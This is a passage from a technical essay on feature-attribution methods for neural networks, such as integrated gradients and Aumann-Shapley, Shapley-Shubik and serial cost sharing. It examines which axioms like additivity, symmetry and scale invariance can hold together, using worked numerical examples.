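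4. An agent's share of any cost is now a sum over edges. Each edge contributes the cost increase along it, times the flow on it, times the fraction of that flow that belongs to the agent. Dummy requires each edge to belong entirely to the agent whose quantity rises on it, because otherwise an agent could pay for a cost that it doesn't affect. And any unit flow through such a grid is a weighted average of single routes.

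With one unit of a and two of b, the grid has three routes, since a's unit can come before, between or after b's two units. For the cost a²b, a's share is 0 if its unit comes first, 1 if it comes between b's units, and 2 if it comes last. If a method sends half the flow along the a-first route and a quarter along each of the others, a's share is 0 + ¼ + ½ = ¾.

Moulin and Vohra show that without the dummy axiom, the flow remains but an edge can be charged to any agent. This allows rules such as splitting every cost in fixed proportions or in proportion to the quantities demanded. They also show that dummy can be replaced by an apparently weaker condition, which requires an agent to pay the entire cost if serving all the others costs nothing.

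For the continuous metric a²b, Friedman's theorem implies that completeness, additivity and dummy barely restrict the answer. Raising a first assigns 0 to a and 2 to b, raising b first assigns 2 to a and 0 to b, and a weighted average of these two routes can produce any split in between. In an earlier working paper, Friedman noted that the minimum of any concave function over the set of methods occurs at a path method, so the smallest and largest possible shares of a component each come from a single route. When all of component i's mixed derivatives have the same sign, these are the routes that move it first and last. Its share must then lie between the effect of switching it on alone from the baseline and the effect of removing it from the actual state. Both effects can be computed with four runs of the network. If they are close, the choice among these methods hardly matters for that component.

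Examples with two components also generalize more than they appear to. Friedman proved that, under a mild consistency condition linking problems with different numbers of agents, the two-agent versions of the Aumann-Shapley and serial methods each have only one additive extension to larger groups. The two-agent Shapley-Shubik method has several such extensions, but only one is both scale invariant and independent of the agents' names.

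### What the theorem needed in machine learning

To justify integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues first used Friedman's theorem in 2017 to argue that only path methods satisfy their axioms. This step failed because the axioms did not exclude paths that double back. They then argued that integrated gradients is the only path method that treats symmetric inputs equally.

In the running example, a path that is allowed to double back could make a loop before heading to the activations. From the baseline, it raises b to 2, which has no effect while a is 0, and then raises a to 1, which adds 2 to a's share. It then lowers b to 0, which subtracts 2 from b's share, and returns to the baseline by lowering a to 0, which has no effect while b is 0. Taking the straight line from there to the activations gives total shares of 10/3 for a and −4/3 for b. They sum to 2, as completeness requires,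 and the method also satisfies additivity and dummy. Since the path can repeat the loop any number of times, these axioms alone would allow a's share to exceed a thousand.

Non-decreasing positivity, the axiom that Lundstrom and colleagues added, rules out a negative share for b, because a²b never falls on a one-way route from baseline to actual state. As with the economists' positivity axiom, if a smooth metric does fall somewhere, adding a steep enough linear function makes it non-decreasing, and Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum. Completeness, additivity and dummy fix the linear function's shares, and subtracting these leaves the original metric's shares as a weighted average over one-way routes. The result extends to ReLU networks if the routes don't run along kinks.

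Lundstrom and colleagues found the same gap in two later papers that used theorems from cost sharing. They left open whether, without the extra axiom, every method that meets the 2017 conditions is at least an average over paths, including paths that double back, and nobody has since shown the answer. The axiom is also somewhat harder to justify for hidden components, because moving the inputs in a straight line can make a neuron's activation rise and then fall.

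### Symmetry and units

The symmetry axiom requires two components to get equal shares if swapping them never changes the metric and they have the same baseline and the same actual value. Lerma and Lucas proved that, on a path where each component moves in only one direction, the axiom forces two components with equal endpoints to stay equal along the whole path. The axiom doesn't constrain components with different endpoints, and two activations in a real network are almost never exactly equal.

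Lerma and Lucas use this freedom in their counterexample to the uniqueness claim, a formula whose routes are straight when a and b have the same endpoints and curved otherwise. In the running example, the formula makes a equal t² and b equal t + t², which gives shares of 22/15 and 8/15 instead of 4/3 and 2/3. Lerma and Lucas intended the routes never to double back, but some do. When a ends at 1 and b at 5, for example, a falls below zero before it rises. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give another curved route that never doubles back and still preserves symmetry.

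Lerma and Lucas concede that their route is artificial and see no reason to use it instead of the straight line. The serial method is a more natural example of the same point. It preserves symmetry because it raises components with equal endpoints together. It also follows a single one-way route that is usually not straight. Economists were already studying it in the 1990s.

Adding affine scale invariance, which requires shares to stay the same when one changes a component's units or zero point, fixes this problem. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that integrated gradients is the only method based on a single one-way route that satisfies both this axiom and symmetry. Suppose we rescale every component so that its baseline is 0 and its actual value is 1. Scale invariance means the route on this scale determines the route on every other scale. All components now have the same endpoints, so symmetry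 makes them move together, along the diagonal. Converting back to the original units stretches the diagonal into the straight line from baseline to actual state. The serial method violates scale invariance. If we measure b in units twice as large, its actual value becomes 1, the serial route becomes straight, and the shares change from 2/3 and 4/3 to 4/3 and 2/3.

This theorem does not settle the choice between the Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik methods. The Shapley-Shubik method also satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance, and the theorem excludes it only because it averages over several paths. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to it mainly because it requires too much computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs and 10,000! possible orders, whereas integrated gradients needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations. This objection is much weaker inside a network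 when there are few components. A layer with 12 attention heads has only 4,096 on-off combinations, so its Shapley-Shubik shares can be computed exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues also worried that mixtures of baseline and actual values may be unlike anything the network saw in training. That worry does apply to hidden activations, but it also applies to points on the straight line.

### Going through an intermediate baseline

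In the literature on sharing a surplus, "path independence" has another meaning, which comes from Moulin's work in the 1980s. It requires that dividing an amount in stages give the same result as dividing it all at once. Calleja, Llerena and Sudhölter (2020), in *Constrained welfare egalitarianism in surplus-sharing problems*, state it as

f(x, t + t′) = f(x, t) + f(x + f(x, t), t′)

where x is what the agents have at the start, and t and t′ are the amounts to divide in each stage. They study a rule that always gives to the poorest agents until they catch up with the next poorest. In their example, four agents have 1, 3, 8 and 0, and there are 8 units to divide. The rule gives them 3, 1, 0 and 4. If it divides only 4 units at first, it gives 1.5, 0, 0 and 2.5, and from the new starting point it divides the other 4 into 1.5, 1, 0 and 1.5. The totals are the same as before.

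In attribution, one can also split the change from the baseline to the actual state at an intermediate state and add the shares from the two stages. Under the Aumann-Shapley method, the sums match the direct shares only in special cases, such as when the intermediate state lies on the straight line between the two. In the running example, suppose we stop at a = 1 and b = 1. Going there from zero gives a and b shares of 2/3 and 1/3, and the rest of the way adds 1 to the share of b. The totals are 2/3 and 4/3, which are the serial shares, because the two straight segments make up the serial route. So a researcher who explains the change from prompt A to prompt B, then from B to prompt C, and adds the results may rank the components differently from one who compares A with C directly, even though both sets of shares satisfy completeness.

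### Other routes

Machine-learning researchers have proposed many alternatives to the straight line, mostly for images, where integrated gradients tends to produce noisy maps. *Blur Integrated Gradients* starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) moves the inputs with the smallest slopes first, to avoid regions where the slopes are erratic. Its path therefore depends on the metric, which Friedman's theorem doesn't allow, and additivity generally fails because the path for the sum of two metrics may differ from the path for either one.

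*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses a standard matrix decomposition to build up the image from its most important structure to its finest detail. The claimed advantage is that this requires no search for the best path and no generative model, which some earlier methods use to keep intermediate images realistic.

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, replace each point on the route with a probability distribution over inputs. The distribution starts out broad and gradually concentrates around the actual input, and the shares sum to the change in the network's average output. They aim to reduce what they call shadows. In one test, they moved a small bump in a two-variable function around a circle while measuring the shares at a fixed point far from the bump. The integrated gradients shares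 changed substantially when the bump crossed the straight line. A bump between the two ends of a route can't affect the total, so only the split changed. Their method showed a weaker version of the same effect. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two image classifiers, their method came first or second on every measure they report, with the largest gains on measures that use the sign of a share. This is decent evidence for using it on images, but it doesn't show that averaging over distributions would help with hidden activations.

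Some recent proposals change how a method assigns credit along the path, and as a result they break the basic axiom that shares sum to the total. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages the shares over many baselines on the straight line, which gives later slopes more weight. With evenly spread baselines, the running example yields shares of 1 and ½, and the missing ½ is the metric's average value along the line. In *GRALIS*, Fanale (2026) combines switching components on in groups with moving them gradually, and derives the exact shortfall. For metrics in which no variable has an exponent above 1, an interaction among d components gets 1/d of its true value. For the product ab with a baseline of zero, half of the total would go unassigned.

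*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a family of methods that preserve completeness by dividing the actual change in the metric at each step among the components, using weights that sum to 1. One existing method in the family makes the weights proportional to the squares of the slopes. On the straight line in the running example, the slope in a is always four times the slope in b, so a gets 16/17 of the total, or about 1.88, and b gets about 0.12. This method isn't additive, because squaring a sum generally doesn't give the same result as squaring each term and adding.

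## Should shares add up across metrics and prompts?

A method whose shares don't add up across metrics can still divide any single metric exactly, so the lack of additivity shows only when someone combines results. Researchers routinely do this, because their metrics are often differences between two scores or averages over many prompts.

### What additivity makes possible

When the metric is the difference between the "Paris" and "Rome" logits, an additive method gives each component its share of the "Paris" logit minus its share of the "Rome" logit. If a head gets 3 for "Paris" and 2.5 for "Rome", it gets 0.5 for the difference. In a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, 50,000 sets of shares are therefore enough to calculate the shares for all 1.25 billion pairs, whereas a method that isn't additive needs a separate calculation for each pair.

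A head's share of a metric averaged over prompts is the average of its shares on the individual prompts. Because activations differ from prompt to prompt, we treat the head's activation on each prompt as a separate quantity and the average metric as a function of all of them. The head's activation on one prompt can't affect the metric on another, so it is a dummy for that other metric and gets no share of it. The averaging is exact for the Aumann-Shapley method because a straight line through all the prompts' activations at once is also a straight line on each prompt.

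However, we must compute the shares on each prompt before averaging them. Suppose the metric is ab, and the activations a and b are 2 and 0 on one prompt and 0 and 2 on another. The metric is 0 on both prompts, but it is 1 at the average activations, where a and b are both 1. Shares computed from those averages would divide up a change in the metric that occurred on neither prompt.

### Removal effects rescaled to the total

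An obvious way to make removal effects sum to the total change is to multiply them all by the same factor. This restores completeness but breaks additivity. With a = b = 1 and a baseline of zero:

| Metric | Removal effects of a and b | Total | Rescaled shares of a and b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2a | 2 and 0 | 2 | 2 and 0 |
| ab | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| 2a + ab | 3 and 1 | 3 | 9/4 and 3/4 |

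The removal effects in the last row are the sums of those above. The rescaled shares are not, because the rescaling factor is 1 for the first metric, 1/2 for the second and 3/4 for the third. Additivity requires shares of 5/2 and 1/2, which are also the Aumann-Shapley shares.

Component b therefore accounts for 25 percent of the behavior if an analyst uses one metric, and 17 percent if the analyst divides that metric into two and adds the results. *Additive rules for the quasi-linear bargaining problem* raises the concern that when a bargaining solution is not additive, people can manipulate the outcome by choosing whether to settle a problem whole or in parts. An auditor could similarly manipulate the shares by choosing how to divide a metric.

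Rescaling has a worse defect, which is that it can reverse the signs of the shares or make them far larger than the effects they are based on. *ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) discusses this rule and its mirror image, which rescales the effects of switching on each component alone. In its example of the mirror image, one component alone changes the metric by −3, the other alone by 2, and both together by 1. The separate effects sum to −1, so the scaling factor is −1 and the shares are 3 and −2, with the positive share going to the component that lowers the metric. In another example, the separate effects are 10 and −9 and the total is 15, so the shares are 150 and −135. The same can happen when removal effects have opposite signs. These are good reasons to avoid rescaling even if one doesn't care about additivity.

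### Reporting steps that break additivity

Additive shares can easily stop being additive when a researcher summarizes them. Taking absolute values can break additivity. If a head adds 3 to the logits of both "Paris" and "Rome", its absolute share is 3 for each logit but 0 for their difference. Applying a threshold can also break it. A component with a share of 0.3 for each of two metrics is below a cutoff of 0.5 for both, but its share of their sum is 0.6, which is above the cutoff. The circuit for a combined behavior can therefore include components that appear in neither of the separate circuits.

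Averaging a component's shares over a dataset measures its effect on the average metric, but can hide effects that cancel out. Suppose the metric measures a model's willingness to approve a loan, and one component adds 1 for half the applicants and subtracts 1 for the other half. Its average share is correctly zero, since it doesn't change the average. But if the two halves are different groups of people, this may be the component that an auditor most needs to find.

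Researchers can prevent the cancellation by averaging absolute shares, or by taking the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared share:

| Share on each prompt | Mean | Mean absolute value | Root mean square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 on half the prompts, −1 on the rest | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 on every prompt | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 on one prompt in 100, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

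The root mean square distinguishes the first and third components from the rest but not from each other, and neither of the last two columns generally sums to a meaningful total. The average squared share equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so a researcher who reports the mean and the standard deviation gives the same information and keeps an additive column. If the auditor already suspects how the prompts divide, averaging within each group is better still. In the loan example, this gives shares of 1 and −1, both of which are additive. Sorting prompts by the sign of the share doesn't work, because each component would then have its own groups.

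The method is still additive when one metric is a nonlinear function of another, but the shares for one no longer determine the shares for the other. For example, the probability of the first of two possible answers is a nonlinear function of their logit difference. On one prompt, component a alone moves the logit difference from 0 to 2, which raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88. On another, component b alone moves the difference from 4 to 8, which raises the probability by only 0.018. Averaged over the two prompts, the logit shares are 1 for a and 2 for b, while the probability shares are 0.19 and 0.009. Ranking components by their probability shares therefore mostly reflects the prompts on which the model was undecided.

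The probabilities of different answers add, so a component's shares for the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome" sum to its share for the probability of either one. Its shares over the whole vocabulary sum to zero, because the total probability is always 1.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and researchers use it to compare a model's whole output before and after a change. Suppose two answers are equally likely at the baseline. A single component that adds 1 to the logit difference produces a divergence of 0.12. If a second component also adds 1, the divergence is 0.43 and each component's share is about 0.22. The first component's share nearly doubles, even though it still adds 1 to the logit difference.

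### Convenience or fairness?

The accounting argument for additivity is persuasive when the categories are arbitrary labels for parts of one bill. But the axiom applies to every way of writing a metric as a sum, including sums of pieces that no accountant would use as categories or researcher would study as behaviors. Samet and Tauman's derivation, for instance, relies on splitting 6a²b into pieces such as −2(a + b)³ and using their shares to determine the share of 6a²b. Applying additivity to such pieces makes the theorem provable, but gives little reason to think the division is fair.

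Moulin's survey *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing* (2002) shows that, loosely speaking, every additive cost sharing method corresponds to a rule for a simpler problem, rationing one good among people whose claims exceed the supply. Suppose the claims are 1 and 2 and there are 2 units to divide. The proportional rule gives 2/3 and 4/3 and corresponds to the Aumann-Shapley method. Dividing the good equally, with no one getting more than their claim, gives 1 and 1 and corresponds to the serial method. Serving people in random order gives 1/2 and 3/2 on average and corresponds to the Shapley-Shubik method. Accepting additivity therefore reduces the choice of a cost sharing method to a choice among such rules. Moulin called non-additive methods a promising direction for research.

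Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* that additivity does harm. They rank components by Shapley value, switch them on in that order, and score the ranking by adding up the metric's values after each step, so a higher score means a better ranking. Their example has two metrics on the same four components. The Shapley ranking is 4, 3, 2, 1 for the first metric and 1, 2, 3, 4 for the second, and each is the best of the 24 possible orders for its metric. For the sum of the metrics, the Shapley ranking is 1, 4, 3, 2, which is the worst order. They found this example immediately by random search, so such cases can't be very rare.

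They attribute the problem to the many ways a metric can change without changing its Shapley values. That is a fair criticism of using Shapley values for this task, but it also applies to other methods. Four components have 16 on-off combinations, so any method that summarizes the metric's 16 values in four numbers, additive or not, must give some very different metrics the same summary.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, make the opposite choice. They consider linearity reasonable for any attribution method and give up completeness and dummy, which they find too restrictive. Their construction assigns shares to functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside, and builds other functions from these. In their example with two inputs between 0 and 1, each input's share is the average of the function over all values of the other input, with its own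 value held fixed. For the metric a, this gives b a share of 1/2 even though b has no effect. So additivity alone does little to ensure that the components responsible get the credit.

### Reaching the same method without additivity

A better argument for additivity is that it follows from a more intuitive requirement. In *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, Young (1985) observes that managers within a firm may change how a product is made if this lowers the costs charged to them. A method should therefore reward efficiency by not raising a product's unit charge when its marginal cost falls at every level of production. Young proved, without assuming additivity, that the Aumann-Shapley method is the only one that satisfies a symmetric version of this principle.

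Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state the symmetric version for networks. The per-unit share of component i is its share divided by the distance it moves, xᵢ − x′ᵢ. If the slope of F in xᵢ is at most the slope of G in xⱼ everywhere between the baseline and actual values, then the per-unit share of i for F must be at most that of j for G. A component that doesn't move gets a share of zero.

The running example shows why this is so powerful. If two slopes are equal everywhere, the axiom applies in both directions, so the per-unit shares are equal too. With a = 1, b = 2 and a baseline of zero:

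1. For a metric that is always 0, both slopes are 0, so a and b have the same per-unit share p. Completeness requires p + 2p = 0, so p = 0. Any component whose slope is always zero therefore gets nothing.
2. For the metric a³/3, component b gets nothing, so a gets the total of 1/3. Its slope is a².
3. For a²b, the slope in b is also a². The per-unit share of b is therefore 1/3, and its share is 2/3. Component a gets the remaining 4/3.

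These are the Aumann-Shapley shares, and the argument never adds two metrics together. Repeating the third step fixes the shares for any polynomial, because each repetition lowers the powers of the other components in the slopes. The result extends to other smooth metrics because the slopes of polynomials can bound theirs from above and below.

The published results assume the following:

| Result | Applies to | Axioms |
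| --- | --- | --- |
| Young, Aumann-Shapley method | Cost functions | Completeness, symmetric monotonicity |
| Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, smooth case | Metrics with convergent power series | Completeness, dummy, linearity, symmetric monotonicity |
| Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, ReLU case | Networks that may have kinks | The same four, plus no negative shares for nondecreasing metrics |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also offer a version for networks with kinks. It leaves out the rule on negative shares and compares the effects of small finite changes instead of slopes.

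Their theorems thus keep the assumption that Young avoided. In the smooth case they don't need it, because none of the three steps requires positive slopes. They do need dummy in one special case, when one component rises by 1 and another falls by 1. Completeness in the first step then requires only that p − p = 0, which is true for any p.

Young's motive doesn't apply to neurons, but part of his principle does. If further training makes a metric at least as sensitive to a component everywhere, and the activations and baseline stay the same, it would be odd for the component's share to fall. But every method based on one-way paths meets this condition. Singling out the straight line also requires comparing different components, which treats a unit of one activation as equivalent to a unit of another. That is much harder to defend when the units are arbitrary.

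A parallel result holds for components that are either on or off. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, proved that only the Shapley value satisfies completeness, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity means that a player's share must not fall if its contribution to every group rises or stays the same. The proof uses only one consequence of this axiom, that a player's share depends only on its own contributions. Young also notes that dummy and linearity together imply this condition.

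Rescaled removal effects let a component's share depend on something besides its own effects. Component b makes the same difference in 2a + ab as in ab, since the term 2a doesn't involve b, yet adding that term raises b's share from 1/2 to 3/4. This seems a more serious problem than a failure of additivity, but for on-off components, any method that keeps completeness and symmetry while giving up additivity must have it too.

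### Methods that give up additivity

Li and colleagues propose a family of methods that approximate the metric by a constant plus a fixed amount for each component that is on. The shares are the fixed amounts that give the best fit over all on-off combinations. Measuring fit by squared errors gives an additive method. With more than two components, any higher power of the errors gives a non-additive method that gives more weight to the largest errors. The non-additive methods keep dummy, equal treatment of interchangeable components, and the rule that a component which never lowers the metric gets no negative share, but they also lose completeness.

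A second option they analyze, the egalitarian least core, gives up only additivity. It picks shares that sum to the total and minimize the largest amount by which any group's shares fall short of what that group achieves alone. Ties go to the shares with the smallest sum of squares. The idea comes from games in which dissatisfied groups can leave, so its rationale is weak for neurons.

Li and colleagues used the ranking score described above to compare six non-additive methods with 11 additive ones on 12 datasets. The method that uses the fifth power of the errors beat the best additive method on eight datasets, by margins from almost nothing to a third. The models were small ensembles of decision trees and the players were their inputs, so the result is at most suggestive for components inside a network.

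Hiraki and colleagues designed ESENSC to save computation. For each component, it averages the effect of switching it on alone and the effect of removing it. It then divides the rest of the total equally among the components with at least one nonzero effect. This takes 2n + 2 runs of the model for n components, so a layer with 12 heads needs 26 runs instead of 4,096. The method satisfies completeness and dummy, and it agrees with the Shapley value when interactions involve no more than two components. On a housing dataset, its results were close to exact Shapley values for both a neural network and a tree model.

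Additivity fails when the set of components that share the leftover changes. Suppose three components raise the metric by 1, but only when all three are on. ESENSC gives each of them 1/3. Now add a fourth component that raises the metric by 1 whatever the others do. The first three get 3/8 each, and the fourth gets 7/8 instead of the 1 it contributes. If the fourth component's effect were only 0.001, it would get about −0.124, a negative share for a component that never lowers the metric. If its effect were exactly zero, it would get nothing. Effects inside a network are rarely exactly zero, so almost every component shares the leftover. ESENSC would then be additive most of the time, but components that do almost nothing would get equal portions of a leftover they didn't create.

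## Which axioms cannot be satisfied together?

For cost functions, a method that satisfies additivity and dummy can average over any one-way routes, so it can split a²b in any proportion. Friedman and Moulin studied four more axioms that narrow the choice. A method that satisfies additivity and dummy can satisfy at most two of the four, and only three of the six pairs are possible. Those three pairs lead to the Shapley-Shubik, serial and Aumann-Shapley methods.

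### The four axioms

In these definitions the baseline is zero, xᵢ is the quantity of component i, and the cost F never falls when a quantity rises.

**Scale invariance** requires that shares not depend on units. *Multi-Service Serial Cost Sharing* (Koster, 1998) defines this to mean that no share changes when we multiply each quantity by a positive constant and adjust the cost function so that the same physical bundle still costs the same.

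**Demand monotonicity** requires that component i's share not fall when xᵢ rises and the other quantities stay the same.

Economists call proportionality **average cost pricing for homogeneous goods**. When the cost depends only on the total quantity, so that F = h(x₁ + … + xₙ), each component's share must equal the average cost per unit times its quantity.

**The upper bound for homogeneous goods** applies to the same costs. It caps component i's share at h(nxᵢ), the total cost if all n components had component i's quantity. This protects small users from costs that only large users cause. For example, if there are two customers and one orders 1 unit, that customer never pays for a cost that arises only when the total exceeds 2 units.

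| Pair of axioms | Methods that satisfy both |
| --- | --- |
| Scale invariance, demand monotonicity | Random order methods, including Shapley-Shubik |
| Demand monotonicity, upper bound | Serial |
| Scale invariance, average cost pricing | Aumann-Shapley |
| Scale invariance, upper bound | None |
| Demand monotonicity, average cost pricing | None |
| Upper bound, average cost pricing | None |

Any three of the axioms include at least one of the impossible pairs, so no larger set is possible either.

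A random order method switches components fully on, one at a time, and averages the results over the possible orders with fixed weights. The Shapley-Shubik method is the random order method that treats all components alike. Sun and Sundararajan state this result with an added condition, that shares change continuously as a quantity approaches zero. This keeps the weights from changing abruptly when a component drops out.

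### How each method fails

Three metrics are enough to show a failure of each method. The table gives a's share.

| Method | ab/(a + b) with b = 1, as a goes from 1 to 3 | a²b at (1, 2), before and after doubling b's unit | (a + b)³ at (1, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aumann-Shapley | 1/4, then 3/16 | 4/3, then 4/3 | 9 |
| Serial | 1/4, then 1/2 | 2/3, then 4/3 | 4 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 1/4, then 3/8 | 1, then 1 | 10 |

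The Aumann-Shapley method violates demand monotonicity on ab/(a + b). This metric never falls as a rises, and it goes from 1/2 to 3/4 when a goes from 1 to 3. The slope in a is b²/(a + b)², which is constant along any straight line from zero, so a's share is ab²/(a + b)². That peaks at a = b and then shrinks toward zero. (The metric has a kink at zero, but adding a small constant to the denominator smooths it and barely changes the numbers.)

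The failure is starker for min(a, b), the smaller of two numbers. With b = 1, raising a from 1/2 to 3 cuts a's Aumann-Shapley share from 1/2 to 0, because b is now the smaller number at every point on the line. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, find it reasonable to give the smaller variable all the credit if one sees it as critical. They also report that the Shapley-Shubik method gives 2.5 and −1.5 when the values are 5 and 1, but this is a mistake. The minimum is 0 until both variables are on, so each gets 1/2.

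The serial method violates scale invariance. For a²b, doubling b's unit swaps the shares of a and b. The share of a approaches 0 as b's unit shrinks and approaches the whole total of 2 as the unit grows. An analyst who can choose the units can therefore produce nearly any split of the total.

The Shapley-Shubik method violates average cost pricing on (a + b)³, where it assigns 10 to a instead of the proportional share of 9. The Aumann-Shapley method assigns 9 to a, and both methods exceed the cap on a's share, which is (2 × 1)³ = 8.

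### Why three pairs conflict

In the last example, average cost pricing requires a share of 9 but the upper bound allows at most 8, so the two axioms cannot both hold.

Scale invariance and the upper bound cannot both hold for the metric (a + b)². Let p be a's share of the metric ab when a and b are both 1.

1. If b is 4 instead, a's share of ab must be 4p. Measuring b in units four times as large turns the metric into 4ab, with both quantities equal to 1.
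2. At a = 1 and b = 4, we can write (a + b)² as a² + 2ab + b². By additivity and dummy, a's share is 1 + 8p.
3. The cap on that share is (2 × 1)² = 4, so p is at most 3/8.
4. Exchanging the roles of a and b shows that b's share of ab at (1, 1) is also at most 3/8. The two shares therefore sum to at most 3/4, but completeness requires them to sum to 1.

Demand monotonicity and average cost pricing also conflict, though less obviously. Under average cost pricing, a component with a large quantity moves early on most routes. A component that has no effect without another one gets less credit when it moves early, so increasing its quantity can reduce its credit.

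Suppose the metric jumps from 0 to 1 once both a and b have passed 1, and let a = 10 and b = 2. Component a gets the credit only on routes where b passes 1 first, and on those routes b has passed 1 by the time the total reaches 2. Average cost pricing must also hold for a metric that rises with the total until the total reaches 2 and then stays flat, so b must supply on average 2/12 of the first 2 units, or 1/3 of a unit. Therefore b can be above 1 when the total reaches 2 on at most a third of the routes, and a's share of the jumping metric is at most 1/3.

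By demand monotonicity, a's share can't have been higher when a was only 2, so at (2, 2) it is at most 1/3. By the same argument with the roles exchanged, b's share is also at most 1/3. The two shares must sum to 1 but can sum to at most 2/3, so no method satisfies both axioms. Smoothing the jump doesn't remove the conflict, because the sum falls short by at least a third.

### Why the other pairs single out a method

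Scale invariance and average cost pricing fix the shares for powers of weighted sums such as (2a + b)³, and those shares determine all the others, as in the earlier derivation of the Aumann-Shapley formula. The other two possible pairs instead rule out routes, which can be shown with just two components.

Scale invariance and demand monotonicity together leave only the routes that finish one component before starting the other. Friedman showed that scale-invariant methods are averages over scale-invariant routes, which keep their shape when we measure each component as a fraction of its full distance. In the earlier example, the metric jumps when both components have passed 1. If we raise a's quantity from 10/9 to 10, its threshold moves from nine tenths of its distance to one tenth. Component a now passes its threshold earlier, so it passes last, and gets the credit, on the same routes or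 fewer. Demand monotonicity doesn't let a's credit fall when its quantity rises, so the routes must be the same. This means that on no route can b pass its threshold while a is between one tenth and nine tenths of its way. The thresholds were arbitrary, and the same argument holds with a and b exchanged, so neither component can move while the other is partway.

Demand monotonicity and the upper bound together require the serial method, in which a and b rise at equal speed. Suppose the metric jumps when a passes 1 or b passes 1.5, whichever happens first. If a's quantity is barely above 1, the upper bound forces a to finish by the time the total is barely above 2, when b is still only about 1. Component a therefore passes its threshold first and gets all the credit. By demand monotonicity, it must still get all the credit when its quantity is larger. The same argument applies to any thresholds,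 so the component with the lower threshold must always reach it first, which only equal speeds guarantee.

*An Axiomatization of the Serial Cost-Sharing Method* (Sprumont, 2010) characterizes the serial method using a stronger version of demand monotonicity, which requires that when a group of agents raise their demands together, they do not all pay less. The Shapley-Shubik method violates this requirement. Suppose the metric is 1 if c exceeds 1/2 and a + b exceeds 1.5, and 0 otherwise. When all three quantities are 1, every component is necessary and each gets 1/3. If a and b both rise to 2, either one is enough alongside c, and the shares of a and b fall to 1/6 each. The serial method gives a and b 1/2 each in both cases.

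### Giving up additivity makes room for a third axiom

Koster studies the Moulin-Shenker rule, a path method whose path depends on the cost function. Each component that has not reached its final value moves at a speed inversely proportional to the cost function's slope in that component, so all such components accumulate charges at the same rate.

For (a + b)³ at (1, 2), the slopes in a and b are equal, so the rule follows the serial route and the shares are 4 and 23. (Koster requires slopes that stay above some positive number, so strictly we should add a tiny multiple of a + b.) If we double b's unit, the metric becomes (a + 2b)³ and the slope in b is twice the slope in a. The rule then moves b at half the speed of a, which is the same physical route, and gives 4 and 23 again, whereas the ordinary serial method gives 9 and 18.

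The rule satisfies scale invariance and demand monotonicity. It also respects the cap, because it agrees with the serial method on homogeneous goods. So three of the four axioms are compatible once additivity is dropped. But the rule has no obvious version for networks, because a zero slope would require infinite speed and a negative slope would move the component backward, and both are common inside a network.

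### Strict marginality

All three standard methods also fail strict marginality, an axiom outside the four. Suppose that, everywhere between the baseline and the actual values, the slope in a component is at least as high for metric G as for metric F. Every method based on one-way routes then gives the component at least as large a share of G as of F. Strict marginality also requires the share of G to be strictly larger if the slope is higher for G in some region.

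Friedman found that none of the standard methods satisfies this. One counterexample starts with the metric a²b, with a = 1 and b = 2, and adds a term that is zero unless b is between 0.3 and 0.5. Within that strip, the term rises as a goes from 0.7 to 0.9 and is otherwise constant in a. The Aumann-Shapley straight line crosses the strip while a is between 0.15 and 0.25, and the serial route crosses it while a is between 0.3 and 0.5. The Shapley-Shubik routes move a only when b is 0 or 2. None of these routes changes a where the new term depends on it, so all three methods give a the same share as before, even though the new metric is more sensitive to a in one region and no less sensitive anywhere else.

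Friedman constructed two methods that satisfy strict marginality, each from infinitely many routes. Any method that satisfies it must spread its routes across many states, because a method can respond only to slopes at the states its routes visit. In a network, a component's share under a standard method therefore contains no information about what the component does for most combinations of activations.

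### Which results carry over to networks

An axiom covers every metric in some class, so a method that satisfies it for all networks also satisfies it for networks whose metrics behave like costs. Such metrics are zero at a zero baseline and never fall as activations rise. If no method can satisfy a set of axioms for these networks, no method can satisfy the set for all networks.

Economists consider only methods with nonnegative shares, but a method for networks might give negative shares even for a metric that behaves like a cost. The two impossibility proofs above that involve the upper bound hold whatever the signs of the shares, because they use only arithmetic on (a + b)² and (a + b)³. The conflict between demand monotonicity and average cost pricing does rely on one-way routes, and therefore on nonnegative shares. But demand monotonicity guarantees nonnegative shares if a component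 that stays at its baseline gets nothing, since its share then starts at zero and cannot fall as the component moves away from its baseline.

The conflict also requires networks that can compute a wide enough range of metrics. Sun and Sundararajan show that the Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik methods coincide if and only if the metric is a sum of single-variable functions and of products in which no variable has an exponent above 1. Within that class, the shared method satisfies scale invariance, demand monotonicity and average cost pricing together. Networks in general can also compute metrics outside the class, such as cubes of sums and metrics that require two variables to both pass a threshold, either exactly or as closely as desired.

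An impossibility result shows only that every method fails on some metric, which may not be the one under study. Sun and Sundararajan cite an observation by Redekop that the Aumann-Shapley method satisfies demand monotonicity when marginal costs increase. A component's share can fall only if its returns diminish somewhere, as a's do in ab/(a + b). This guarantee is of little use for networks, because diminishing returns are common in them. For example, attention weights must sum to 1, so a weight already near 1 has almost no room to grow.

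Uniqueness results carry over only in part. Suppose a theorem shows that only one method satisfies certain axioms for cost functions. Any method for networks that satisfies those axioms and gives nonnegative shares on cost-like metrics must agree with it on those metrics. The theorem doesn't cover metrics that fall.

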